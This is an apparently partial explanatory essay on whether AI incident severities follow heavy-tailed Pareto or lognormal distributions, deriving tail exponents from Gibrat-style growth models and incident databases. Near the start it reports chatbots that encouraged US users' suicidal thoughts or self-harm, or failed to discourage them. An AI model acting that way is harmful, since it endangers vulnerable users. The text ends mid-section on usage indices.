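# Gibrat's Law and the Severity of AI Incidents

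## AI incidents, severity and heavy tails

Under Gibrat's law, the distribution of percentage growth rates does not depend on a thing's current size. Economists have used the law since the 1930s to explain why a few firms or cities are much larger than the rest. AI incidents, meaning events that implicate an AI system in harm or near-harm, also differ enormously in size. If most of them are small, how much larger can the next one be? Since AI systems spread by growing, does the way they grow help to answer that?

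AI incident records can differ greatly in the number of harms they cover. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, so the other six must account for nearly all of the harms. Three of those six were reports of safety tests and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users.

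Between the two years, the number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of counted harms rose at least five thousandfold. These counts do not yet give a distribution of severities. A language model did the counting, and a company's statement about its users does not describe a single event the way a report of a car crash does.

### Severity, footprint and the shape of a tail

The severity of an incident is the size of its harm on a stated scale, such as dollars, people affected or deaths. Each comparison has to use a single scale, because an incident can cost millions of dollars and injure nobody. The footprint of an AI deployment is its size, measured in users, queries, downloads or spending. A chatbot with 100 million users has a large footprint but may never cause a serious incident.

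Gibrat's law could describe how the footprints of AI services grow. If it does, a service with 10,000 users and one with 10 million have the same chance of growing by 20% next month, and the same chance of losing half their users. Some services have a run of good months, their gains compound, and sizes drift far apart even though no service started with an advantage. The law could also describe the growth of a harm in progress, such as a scam or a piece of faulty code that spreads from victim to victim until somebody stops it.

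Most people's intuitions about size come from quantities with thin tails, such as human height. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares heights with the populations of American towns, which have a heavy tail. The tallest adult man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and the smallest town had at most 52, a ratio of at least 150,000.

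Describing tails more exactly requires the survival function, which gives the probability that a quantity exceeds a given value. If severity means the number of people affected, the survival function at 1,000 is the share of incidents that affect more than 1,000 people. Two shapes of this function matter for Gibrat's law.

A Pareto tail is an upper tail in which the survival function falls as a power of size. Above some tail threshold x₀,

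Pr(X > x, given X > x₀) = (x₀ / x)^α

and α is the tail exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α, so a smaller α means a flatter line and a heavier tail. The formula covers only events above the threshold. Small incidents can follow any pattern at all, and Newman notes that many real distributions follow a power law only in the tail.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. Like a Pareto distribution, a lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its survival function keeps getting steeper on logarithmic axes, so its tail eventually thins out faster than any Pareto tail. Proportional growth alone leads towards a lognormal that keeps spreading. A Pareto tail requires a further condition, such as a minimum size or random stopping.

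The word "eventually" matters a lot in practice. The table compares a Pareto tail with α = 1 to a lognormal with median x₀ and a standard deviation of 2 in its natural logarithm. These values are only illustrative.

| Size, as a multiple of x₀ | Chance of exceeding it, Pareto | Chance of exceeding it, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 3,600 |
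| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 485,000 |

A few hundred incidents are too few to reliably tell these two distributions apart. But at 10,000 times the threshold, in the range that matters for catastrophes, they differ by a factor of almost fifty.

### Which exponent?

For a Pareto tail, the survival function, which gives the chance of exceeding a size x, falls as x^(−α). The probability density, which gives the concentration of events around x, falls one power faster, as x^(−α−1). Many authors report the density exponent and also call it α, which makes the two easy to confuse. Newman, for example, describes an artificial data set as having an exponent of 2.5, but its survival exponent is 1.5.

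Here α always means the survival exponent. If a paper reports a density exponent of 2.2, the survival exponent is 1.2, and the probability that an event exceeds 100 times the threshold is 1 in 251. A reader who mistakes 2.2 for the survival exponent will get about 1 in 25,000 and underestimate the probability by a factor of 100.

### What different values of α imply

These figures follow directly from the formula.

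| α | More than 10 × threshold | More than 100 × threshold | Mean, in multiples of threshold | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 in 5.5 | about 1 in 30 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 251 | 6 | infinite |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | infinite |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | finite |

According to Newman, most power laws in nature have density exponents between 2 and 3, which means α between 1 and 2. An α of 1.2 would be typical, while 0.74 would mean an unusually heavy tail.

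The opening question now has a conditional answer. Suppose n incidents lie above the threshold, all independent draws from the same distribution. The next one sets a new record with probability 1/(n + 1), and this is true for any continuous distribution. What the Pareto tail adds is the margin. Given that the next incident does break the record, the chance that it exceeds the old record more than tenfold is 10^(−α): about 1 in 16 at α = 1.2, and better than 1 in 6 at α = 0.74. The size of the old record drops out of the calculation altogether. So a Pareto tail offers no comfort from having already seen something very bad, whereas under a lognormal the likely margin shrinks as the record grows. (All of this assumes stationarity, meaning that the distribution does not change with time. For AI that is a big assumption.)

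The mean severity is infinite when α is 1 or less because larger incidents do not become rare fast enough to offset their size. If the severities above the threshold are divided into tenfold bands (1 to 10 times the threshold, 10 to 100, and so on), each band holds fewer incidents than the one below it, but each incident is about ten times as large. At α = 1.2, each band adds about 63% as much total harm as the one below, so the sum converges. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and at α = 0.74, each adds about 1.8 times as much as the one below, so in both cases the sum grows without limit. The variance depends on squared sizes, which give large incidents more weight, so it is already infinite at α = 2.

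The number of people who can be harmed and the amount of money that can be lost are both limited, so any real severity distribution has an upper limit and a finite mean. But when α is 1 or below, the mean depends on that limit. At α = 0.74, raising the limit tenfold raises the mean by roughly 80%, and the incidents already on record provide almost no information about where the limit is.

Averages become unreliable well before that point. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* illustrates this with a set of events sized between 0 and 100. Adding one event of size 10,000 moves the mean from about 4 to about 14, while the median stays near 3. The same chapter reports that the top 1% of musical artists earn around 77% of all artists' revenue. If that revenue followed a Pareto distribution across its whole range, α would be about 1.06. At α = 1.2 the top 1% would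 hold 46% of the total, and at α = 2 they would hold 10%. If the harm from incidents followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, a safety team that prevented all but the worst 1% of incidents would prevent only about half the damage.

### Where the idea comes from

Robert Gibrat proposed in a 1931 French book on economic inequality that a firm's proportional growth rate is independent of its size. This law leads to a lognormal distribution of firm sizes. Later writers applied the same reasoning to cities and incomes, with mixed results. City sizes look lognormal over their whole range but close to Pareto among the largest cities. Economists still disagree about whether the law holds for firms.

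The idea entered AI safety through a broader concern about extreme events. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) pointed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to market movements, created a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They expected future machine learning systems to encounter more extreme events than today's because they would operate in larger, more connected environments with more feedback loops. They cited Michael Mitzenmacher's history of the processes that generate power laws and lognormals, which leads to the relevant literature, but they did not choose among those processes or fit any of them to data.

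Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability and use the equation to sort safety measures. In their example, a chemical plant can lower its risk by using safer chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers protective clothing. They call the equation notional and add that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The equation therefore implies nothing about the shape of the severity distribution, although multiplying many independent random factors does tend to give a lognormal.

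*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* gives the clearest statement that "multiplicative phenomena can lead to long tails". To identify such a system, the chapter suggests asking whether one part can rapidly affect many others and whether a single event can trigger a cascade. Its AI example is a network of models that make decisions about weapons, where one model's error leads others to make harmful decisions. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, the chapter's page of review questions, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually cannot attack many people at once, so even the worst attack accounts for a small part of the total harm. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may cause most of the damage.

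The contrast carries over to AI fairly well. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian is like a shark attack, while a flaw in a model that thousands of companies have built into their products could spread like a fire. AI incidents are therefore likely to be a mixture of the two kinds, and a mixture need not have the tail of either component over the range observed so far. The textbook's classification is also too coarse to settle which tail AI incidents have. It separates thin tails from long ones and allows for cases in between, but lognormal and Pareto tails both count as long, and they imply very different probabilities of a catastrophe.

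### Two claims to test

"AI incidents follow Gibrat's law" runs together two claims that could come apart:

- The upper tail of AI incident severity is Pareto.
- Proportional growth, of deployments or of harms, is the reason.

The severity of AI incidents could have a Pareto tail even if it doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Newman reports the conventional view that different mechanisms produce power laws in different cases. Urban researchers who defined cities by clusters of population instead of legal boundaries found a Pareto distribution over almost the whole range of sizes, but they also found that growth rates varied systematically with size, which contradicts Gibrat's law. For AI, Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, derives heavy-tailed damage without proportional growth, from sudden jumps that occur when a fluctuating control parameter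 crosses a critical threshold. Conversely, growth could be perfectly proportional and severity still lognormal, if whatever condition produces a Pareto tail is missing.

The two claims also require different data. Testing the first requires many severities on a single scale, with enough of them far above the threshold to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. A list of final severities, however long, is not enough to test the second, which requires measuring the same deployments or the same harms at successive times and checking whether their percentage growth depends on their size.

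There appears to be no published test of Gibrat's law on AI incident severities. Perrier's argument is theoretical, and the textbook's is a general expectation about connected systems. The argument can still be examined one step at a time to see which steps anyone has measured, for AI or for something similar, such as losses from cyberattacks.

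## How proportional growth produces a lognormal or a Pareto tail

The first step of the argument, from proportional growth to a heavy tail, is purely mathematical, so it needs no data about AI. A stabilising condition turns Gibrat's spreading lognormal into a Pareto tail, but this condition can be so slight that people often overlook the need for it. In *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, Mitzenmacher (2003) found that lognormal and power law distributions "connect quite naturally".

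### Proportional growth on its own

Take an AI service with S₀ users and multiply its size each month by a random growth factor A. After t months,

S_t = S₀ × A₁ × A₂ × … × A_t

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln S_t = ln S₀ + ln A₁ + ln A₂ + … + ln A_t

Gibrat's law here means that A has the same distribution whatever the service's current size. If the factors are also independent from month to month, ln S_t is a sum of many independent terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately normal when no term dominates, so S_t is approximately lognormal even if the monthly factors are not. Beare and Toda (2019), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, trace this reasoning to Gibrat's 1931 book, which required many causes of change, each small compared with the total and each with a proportional effect that did not depend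 on size.

*Gibrat's law for cities* (Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, 2009) describes how the distribution changes over time. If ln A has mean m and standard deviation s, then after t steps the logarithm of size has moved by mt on average and has a standard deviation of s√t. The standard deviation therefore keeps growing, but more slowly with each step.

Suppose that a service either doubles or halves in size at each step, on the toss of a fair coin. After 100 steps the standard deviation is 10 doublings, so about one service in six is at least 1,000 times its original size and about one in six has shrunk to a thousandth or less. After 400 steps, these factors become a million and a millionth. The economist Michał Kalecki objected to Gibrat in 1945 that the variance of log size grows forever, so the sizes never settle into a stationary distribution.

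The coin example also shows that average growth can differ from typical growth. The average growth factor is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25, so the average size rises by 25% a step. The median service stays the same size because it has as many halvings as doublings. A shrinking minority of very large services accounts for all of the average growth. In continuous time, if μ is the mean growth rate and σ its volatility, the logarithm of size typically grows at a rate of μ − σ²/2, so a volatile quantity can grow on average while most examples of it shrink.

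As a lognormal spreads, it also gets harder to tell from a Pareto tail. Malevergne and colleagues rewrite the lognormal density as a power law whose apparent exponent rises slowly with size. When the standard deviation of log size is 3.4, that exponent changes by at most 0.3 over a thousandfold range of sizes. The coin-tossing services reach that standard deviation after only 24 steps. Someone who plotted their sizes then could easily see a straight line and report an α, but the line would keep bending at larger sizes, and a later plot would give a different slope.

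### A lower floor

The oldest way to get a Pareto tail from proportional growth is to set a minimum size. David Champernowne published a model of incomes with such a minimum in 1953, and Xavier Gabaix applied a similar model to cities in 1999.

The doubling-and-halving service shows why a floor works. Let the chance of doubling be 1/3 and the chance of halving 2/3, and let a service at the floor stay there when it would otherwise halve. The possible sizes are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in multiples of the floor. For the distribution to hold still, the number of services that move up from one level to the next must equal the number that come back down:

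(1/3) × (number at one level) = (2/3) × (number at the level above)

So services at each level are twice as large as those one level below and half as numerous, which gives a Pareto tail with α = 1. If the chance of doubling is 1/4 instead, each level holds a third as many services as the one below, and 1 service in 2,187 reaches 128 times the floor, compared with 1 in 128 before.

The same balance works when growth is continuous. Let y be the logarithm of size and f(y) the density of services there. Two flows cross any given level. Typical growth carries services along at the rate (μ − σ²/2) f(y), which is a downward flow if typical growth is negative. Random fluctuations carry services from crowded levels to emptier ones at the rate −(σ²/2) f′(y), which is an upward flow, since the lower levels are more crowded. In a steady state the two flows cancel:

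(μ − σ²/2) f(y) = (σ²/2) f′(y)

The solution is an exponential in y, and an exponential in log size is a power law in size. Its exponent is

α = 1 − 2μ/σ²

For example, if μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.5 a year, then α = 1.4. The formula gives a positive α only if μ is less than σ²/2, meaning that typical log growth is negative. The average size is finite only if α exceeds 1, which requires μ itself to be negative.

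*Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2009) explains that the biggest cities or firms can come from a process in which sizes typically shrink because size is measured relative to the average. A city that grows by 1% a year in a country whose cities grow by 2% is shrinking on that measure. Gabaix also shows that α = 1/(1 − floor/average), so a floor at 10% of the average size gives α = 1.11 and a floor at 1% gives α = 1.01. A low floor is the standard explanation for why city sizes in many countries have an exponent near 1.

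Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, show that a fixed floor has no lasting effect when typical growth is positive. Services drift away from the floor, rarely come back, and spread out into the same lognormal as before. A Pareto tail survives only if the floor rises fast enough that the typical service keeps falling back towards it.

The tail also takes time to form. Sornette and Cont find that at any finite time, the power law holds only up to some size, with a lognormal decline beyond it, because nothing has yet had time to grow larger. In the example with a 1/3 chance of doubling, a service that grows from the floor to 1,000 times the floor takes around 30 steps to do so.

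### Small inflows

A floor is a rather artificial device. Harry Kesten studied a gentler one in 1973, in which a small random amount B arrives at each step regardless of current size:

S_next = A × S + B

For a chatbot, A would cover everything that scales with its user base, such as word of mouth and cancellations, and B would be a small, steady inflow of users who join regardless of how many it already has.

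The exponent follows in three lines. When S is very large, B hardly matters, so S_next exceeds x when S exceeds x/A. Suppose that the tail has settled into the form Pr(S > x) = C x^(−α). Then averaging over the possible values of A gives

C x^(−α) = E[C (x/A)^(−α)] = C x^(−α) E[A^α]

and the two sides agree only if

E[A^α] = 1

where E means the average. Gabaix names this Champernowne's equation, because Champernowne had already derived it in a 1937 doctoral dissertation. These three lines assume that a steady Pareto tail exists. Kesten's theorem supplies the missing proof, on the conditions that typical log growth is negative and that B does not have a heavier tail than the one the equation predicts.

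For the service that doubles with probability 1/3 and otherwise halves, substituting z = 2^α turns the equation into z/3 + 2/(3z) = 1, which has the solutions z = 1 and z = 2. The useful solution is z = 2, which gives α = 1, because z = 1 gives α = 0, which does not define a distribution. If the service doubles with probability 1/4, the equation is z/4 + 3/(4z) = 1, and its useful solution is z = 3, so α = log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

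These are the same exponents that the floor produced. Sornette and Cont prove that α solves E[A^α] = 1 for a broad class of processes that push small values away from zero, whatever the details of the push. They also simulated a case in which existing size shrank by an average of 2% a step, drawing A uniformly between 0.48 and 1.48 and B uniformly between 0 and 1. The equation gives α of about 1.47 for this case, and the simulated values showed a power-law tail.

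The inflow B does not appear in the equation. Malevergne and colleagues stress that any nonzero inflow, however small, switches the tail from lognormal to Pareto. They explain that without an inflow, a service may have a lucky run and become huge, but it eventually dwindles away for good. The inflow keeps restarting the process, so some services are always in the middle of a lucky run. The probability of a run falls exponentially with its length, while the size it leads to grows exponentially, and combining the two exponentials gives a power law.

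(Strictly speaking, growth in fixed steps leaves a ripple in the tail. Kevei (2016), in *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case*, proves that when all the steps are multiples of one log step, the survival function is x^(−α) times a factor that can repeat periodically in log size. An old gambling puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, has such a tail: a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, with the prize doubling at each toss. The chance of winning more than x is between 1/x and 2/x, and it falls in jumps. The ripple does not change α, and it vanishes if growth factors vary smoothly, as they presumably do for real services.)

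### Random ages

A Pareto tail can also arise because things of different ages have had different amounts of time to grow. Unlike the previous two conditions, this third route does not require the typical service to shrink, either absolutely or relative to something else.

Start with growth at a steady rate μ and no randomness at all, so that a deployment of age T has size X₀e^(μT). Suppose that ages follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, meaning that the share of deployments older than t is e^(−λt). A deployment exceeds size x only if it is older than ln(x/X₀)/μ. Therefore

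Pr(X > x) = e^(−λ ln(x/X₀)/μ) = (x/X₀)^(−λ/μ)

and α = λ/μ. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, use this one-line calculation to introduce a general result about processes that grow exponentially and stop, or come under observation, at a random time.

Deployment ages are exponentially distributed whenever the number of new launches has been growing at a constant percentage rate. If launches grow at rate λ, the number of launches a years ago was e^(−λa) times today's number, so the number of deployments of age a is e^(−λa) times the number of brand-new ones. Reed makes the same argument about incomes in *The Pareto, Zipf and other power laws*, where time spent in the workforce is roughly exponential if recruitment has grown at a roughly constant rate. If a constant fraction of deployments also shuts down each year, regardless of age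 or size, the survivors' ages are still exponential, but λ becomes the growth rate of launches plus the closure rate.

Suppose μ is 1.0 a year and λ is 1.2 a year, both continuously compounded. Each deployment's size then multiplies by 2.7 every year and, with no closures, the number of launches multiplies by 3.3.

| Age in years | Share of deployments at least this old | Size at this age, in multiples of the starting size |
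|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 in 11 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 1 in 122 | 55 |
| 6 | about 1 in 1,300 | 403 |
| 8 | about 1 in 15,000 | about 3,000 |

Size grows by a constant factor from each even year to the next, while the share of deployments that last that long shrinks by a constant factor. Together, these produce a Pareto tail, here with α = 1.2.

Real growth is volatile, and adding volatility σ changes the answer slightly. The easiest way to find the new α is through averages of powers of size. For a deployment of age t, with starting size 1, the average of X^s is e^(g(s)t), where

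g(s) = (σ²/2)s² + (μ − σ²/2)s

Older deployments contribute larger values, but they are rarer by the factor e^(−λt). Averaged over all ages, the total is finite only as long as g(s) is less than λ. A Pareto tail with exponent α has finite averages of X^s for s below α and infinite ones from α upwards, so α must be the point where g(s) reaches λ. In other words, α is the positive root of

(σ²/2)α² + (μ − σ²/2)α − λ = 0

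With μ = 1.0, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1.2 a year, this is 0.125α² + 0.875α − 1.2 = 0, and α is about 1.17. This will serve as the base case from here on. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements of anything. (Anyone who checks the formula against Reed's paper should know that it contains a slip. Reed writes that α falls as λ rises, but the quadratic gives the opposite.)

In the base case, about 1 deployment in 255 is more than 100 times its starting size. If every deployment were instead exactly ten months old, the average age when λ = 1.2, the same growth process would produce lognormal sizes, and the chance of exceeding 100 times the starting size would be less than one in a quadrillion. So nearly all of the tail comes from the spread of ages. The largest deployments are mostly old ones that had ordinary luck, with some younger ones that had very good luck.

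Random ages also produce a power law below the starting size. Its exponent is β, where −β is the negative root of the quadratic. Reed found this lower tail in US data for 1998, in both men's incomes and the populations of settlements. A hard floor produces no such tail, so the smallest deployments could in principle help to show which mechanism is at work. However, with β at about 8.2 in the base case, few deployments would be far below the starting size.

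The same mathematics applies to a process that stops at a random time. Reed suggests the example of forest fires, where the burnt area may grow in proportion to its size until heavy rain stops it. If the rain has the same chance λ of arriving on any day, the final burnt areas have a Pareto tail with the same α. A harm that spreads until somebody intervenes could behave similarly, with λ as the rate of intervention.

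### Growth that follows popularity

An older model produces a Pareto tail without using ages. In *On a class of skew distribution functions*, Simon (1955) wanted to explain why word frequencies in prose and the number of papers per scientist have such similar distributions. The subjects had nothing in common, so Simon conjectured that the underlying probability mechanisms must be alike.

In the version Gabaix describes, migrants arrive in a country one after another. Each migrant founds a new city with probability q and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its population. In the AI case, the migrants are users and the cities are services. Most new users pick a service according to how many people already use it, and a few become the first users of a new service.

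Suppose that N users have arrived so far. A service with S users attracts the next one with probability (1 − q)S/N, so on average its size grows as N^(1−q). A service founded when there were N₀ users therefore has about (N/N₀)^(1−q) users now. Its size exceeds x if N₀ was less than N x^(−1/(1−q)). Since foundings are spread evenly over the sequence of arrivals, the fraction of services founded that early is x^(−1/(1−q)), and so

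α = 1/(1 − q)

The exponent α is 1.11 if one user in ten starts something new and 2 if half do. No value of this share, q, gives an α below 1, so a measured exponent well under 1 would be evidence against this mechanism.

This is the random-age model in another form. If the total number of users grows at rate r, the number of services also grows at rate r, while each existing service grows at (1 − q)r. The first rate divided by the second is α. Gabaix considers this a weakness for cities, because the number of cities would have to grow faster than the cities themselves, which is implausible for Western Europe. It is much more plausible for a young industry with a constant stream of launches.

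Gabaix's other objection is more serious here. A large service in Simon's model grows through many separate users' choices, so random variation in those choices averages out. The variance of its growth rate is proportional to 1/S, so if one service has 10,000 times as many users as another, the standard deviation of its growth rate is 100 times smaller. Volatility therefore depends on size even though average growth does not, which breaks Gibrat's law as defined here. According to Gabaix, the literature had overlooked this, even after Simon's idea became a popular explanation for website sizes.

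### Growth rates that persist

Everything so far assumes that this month's growth provides no information about next month's. That is doubtful for most products, which tend to have good years and bad years. Beare and Toda extend the random-age model to cover this by letting each unit switch between several states, such as fast and slow growth, with fixed probabilities. The unit can also stop at each step.

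When growth is independent from step to step and the chance of stopping at each step is p, the exponent α solves (1 − p) E[A^α] = 1, which is Champernowne's equation with an allowance for stopping. For persistent states, Beare and Toda use a matrix with an entry for every possible move from one state to another. Each entry is the product of the probability of the move, the probability of surviving it, and the average of A^s during it. The exponent is the value of s at which the matrix's largest eigenvalue, its long-run growth factor per step, equals 1.

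Their simplest example has two states, with growth of 3% and 1% a period, and a stopping rate of 4%. Units spend half of their time in each state. If they alternate every period, they all effectively grow at 2%, and α = 0.04/0.02 = 2. As the states become more persistent, α falls toward 0.04/0.03 = 4/3, as if the slow state did not exist, because units that stay in the fast state for their whole lives come to fill the tail. Most of this fall happens after the chance of staying in the same state passes about 0.8 per period. The share of units above 100 times the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 when α is 2 to 1 in 464 when α is 4/3, even though average growth is the same.

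Beare and Toda found an exponent of about 1.3 in census data on Japanese municipalities from 1970 to 2010. The growth model they fitted without persistence implied an exponent of 8 or 9, which would mean almost no tail. Allowing for persistent states brought the implied exponent close to the observed one. Calculating α from μ, σ and λ alone, as in the base case above, could therefore be far off if fast-growing AI services tend to keep growing fast.

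### Which conditions could describe AI deployments?

None of these models was built for AI, so matching them to AI deployments is a matter of judgment.

The floor that produces a Pareto tail has no obvious counterpart among AI services. The owner of a failing chatbot shuts it down, and nothing keeps it at some minimum number of users. A data set might include only services with more than 10,000 users, but that cutoff only determines which services are counted. Services that fall below it drop out of the data, while the model requires them to stay and have another chance to grow. The model also requires the typical service to shrink relative to the floor, which seems unlikely during an AI boom.

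Inflows are more plausible. An assistant that comes preinstalled on new phones gains some users every month however popular it is. But Kesten's result still requires that the existing user base would typically shrink without the inflow, so that the service survives only because of it. That could be true in a mature market with many cancellations. As long as most services are growing quickly, there is no steady state and so no fixed tail exponent α.

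*Empirical Methods for Dynamic Power Law Distributions in the Social Sciences* (Fernholz, 2018) gives a more general reason for caution about both. For a fixed population of units, with almost no restrictions on how each one grows, a stationary distribution exists only if higher-ranked units grow more slowly on average than lower-ranked ones. This condition contradicts Gibrat's law at the bottom of the range, where a floor or an inflow helps small units but does not affect large ones. In a fixed set of AI services, the leaders must therefore tend to lose share to the rest. If they keep gaining share, the distribution keeps changing.

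The random-age model fits AI deployments best, because new ones appear all the time, their ages differ, and the model allows rapid growth. Simon's mechanism could work alongside it, since download rankings and word of mouth steer new users towards popular services. However, applying the random-age result to AI has two problems.

AI deployments are young, which could shorten the Pareto tail. Reed and Hughes point out in *Power-law distributions from exponential processes* that ages can follow an exponential distribution only up to the time since the first unit appeared. They ignore this limit for biological species, which have had a very long time to evolve, but it could be decisive for AI services. In the base case, the chance that a deployment exceeds 1,000 times its starting size is about 1 in 3,800. If no deployment is more than four years old, the chance falls to less than 1 in a million.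 The straight part of the tail would then cover less than two powers of ten, followed by a lognormal decline.

Deployments also start at very different sizes. A start-up's chatbot may begin with a hundred users, but a large company can add an AI feature to a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. Beare and Toda prove that varied starting sizes leave α unchanged, provided the starting sizes have a thinner tail than the one growth produces. If launches within very large products are common enough, this condition fails, and the tail of AI footprints comes from the sizes of the companies' existing products. Those sizes may also have a Pareto tail, perhaps one produced by proportional growth, but its exponent could not be estimated from the growth rates of AI deployments.

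## From the size of a deployment to the size of a harm

A Pareto tail in the sizes of AI deployments does not imply one in the harms they cause. A drug-dosing tool in a single hospital could kill more people than a translation app with 100 million users. Size or growth could still be connected to severity in two ways. The first is exposure, since a widely used system can affect more people when it fails. The second is growth within the incident, where harm multiplies until someone stops it and the size of the deployment may not matter.

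### Harm in proportion to use

The simplest exposure model writes severity as

S = F × H

where F is the footprint and H is the harm per unit of use. If a medical chatbot has 10 million users and a faulty update gives dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of them, it endangers 1,000 people. H covers everything except size, such as how common the fault is and how many users act on the bad advice. It probably varies enormously between incidents, so one might expect it to reshape the tail, but usually it does not.

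To see why, suppose that Pr(F > x) = C x^(−α) for large x. If H has the value h, severity exceeds x when F exceeds x/h, which has probability C h^α x^(−α). Averaging over all the values of H gives

Pr(S > x) ≈ E[H^α] × Pr(F > x)

This result is called Breiman's lemma. Severity keeps the footprint's α, and H affects only the constant in front. The lemma requires F and H to be independent, and H must not produce too many extreme values. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states that E[H^α] must be finite if the footprint's tail settles into an exact power law. If the tail follows a power law only loosely, a slightly higher power of H must also have a finite average. *Homogeneous mappings of regularly varying vectors* (Dyszewski and Mikosch, 2019) describes the condition as H having a lighter tail than F.

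Any lognormal H meets this condition. Suppose α = 1.17, as in the base case of the random-age model, and footprints are measured in multiples of the tail threshold. If H has a median of 1 and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, then in about a third of incidents H is either more than seven times its median or less than a seventh of it. E[H^α] is then about 15. The tail exponent is still 1.17, but high severities are about 15 times as likely as they would be if H were always 1. Making every deployment about ten times larger would have the same effect.

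However, the straight line starts at a larger severity. The lemma gives a 7.1% chance of a severity above 100, but the exact figure is 4.5%. At 1,000 the two figures are close, at 0.48% and 0.44%. Measuring the slope between severities of 100 and 1,000 would therefore give an exponent of about 1.0, which would make the tail seem heavier than it is.

If H has the heavier tail, severity takes its exponent from H, and the growth of deployments does not affect that exponent. Which tail is heavier could depend on how harm is measured. When severity counts affected users, H is the share of users affected, which cannot exceed 1, so the lemma's condition on H always holds. When severity is measured in dollars, H could easily have a heavy tail, because one user of a trading system might lose more money than a million users of a homework app combined.

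Independence is harder to defend, because large services can afford more safety staff but also attract more attackers. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends the lemma to some kinds of dependence, with applications to insurance risk. But if harm rises steadily with size, as F^b, the exponent changes from α to α/b, because severity exceeds x only when F exceeds x^(1/b).

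Ancient Japanese burial mounds illustrate this division. Watanabe (2026), in *Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration*, analysed 4,545 keyhole-shaped mounds and found an exponent of about 3 for their lengths. Volume grows as the cube of length, and its exponent was about 1. For AI, if harm per use falls somewhat as services grow, b might be 0.8, which would raise the base-case exponent from 1.17 to 1.46.

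### Larger deployments may have more incidents

So far, each deployment has counted once. But an incident database counts incidents, so a service with a billion users probably appears in it more often than one with a thousand.

Suppose that the incident rate rises as F^γ. The density of footprints among deployments falls as F^(−α−1). Among incidents, each deployment appears in proportion to its incident rate, so the density falls only as F^(γ−α−1), and the exponent is α − γ. If the harm in each incident also rises as F^b, the severity exponent is

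(α − γ) / b

The table applies this to footprints with α = 1.17.

| Incident rate and harm per incident | γ | b | Severity exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate at every size, harm proportional to footprint | 0 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Rate rises as the square root of footprint, harm proportional to footprint | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rate and harm both rise as the square root of footprint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
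| Rate and harm both proportional to footprint | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

If every incident harms exactly one person, b is 0 and footprints produce no severity tail at all, however unequal they are.

These exponents depend partly on how a database divides harm into entries. A deployment's expected total harm rises as F^(γ+b), so if harm per use is the same at every size, γ + b = 1. A database that creates one entry for each faulty product has a γ near 0, while one that creates an entry for each victim has a γ near 1. With γ + b = 1 and α at 1.17, the severity exponent is 1.17 when γ is 0 and 2.7 when γ is 0.9, even though the same people are harmed. The chatbot entries described at the start mix both practices, since some are about one person and others cover thousands. An exponent fitted to such a list would partly reflect how its editors grouped victims into entries.

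The formula works only when α is greater than γ. If deployments are sorted into tenfold bands by footprint, each band contributes 10^(γ−α) times as many incidents as the band below it. With α = 0.9 and γ = 1, that factor is 1.26, so the total number of incidents grows without limit as larger bands are added. The formula then gives a negative exponent, which no distribution can have. In reality, the number of possible users limits the total, but incidents would still concentrate in the largest services. Severities would cluster near the maximum instead of thinning out, and one new giant service could change the whole distribution.

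### How fast do incidents rise with usage?

No one appears to have measured γ across AI deployments. The nearest evidence is a comparison of totals over time in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which builds one index of incidents and one of usage for 2023 to 2025. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in how risky and insurable AI appears.

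The incident index averages four series, each measured relative to its 2023 value where possible:

- entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures for content moderation, legal notices and reports of child exploitation material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child exploitation material
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which the authors counted 173 filed in the three years

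The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (small chunks of text or other data) that models processed, and business spending on access to models. The index counts spending twice to balance the consumer series.

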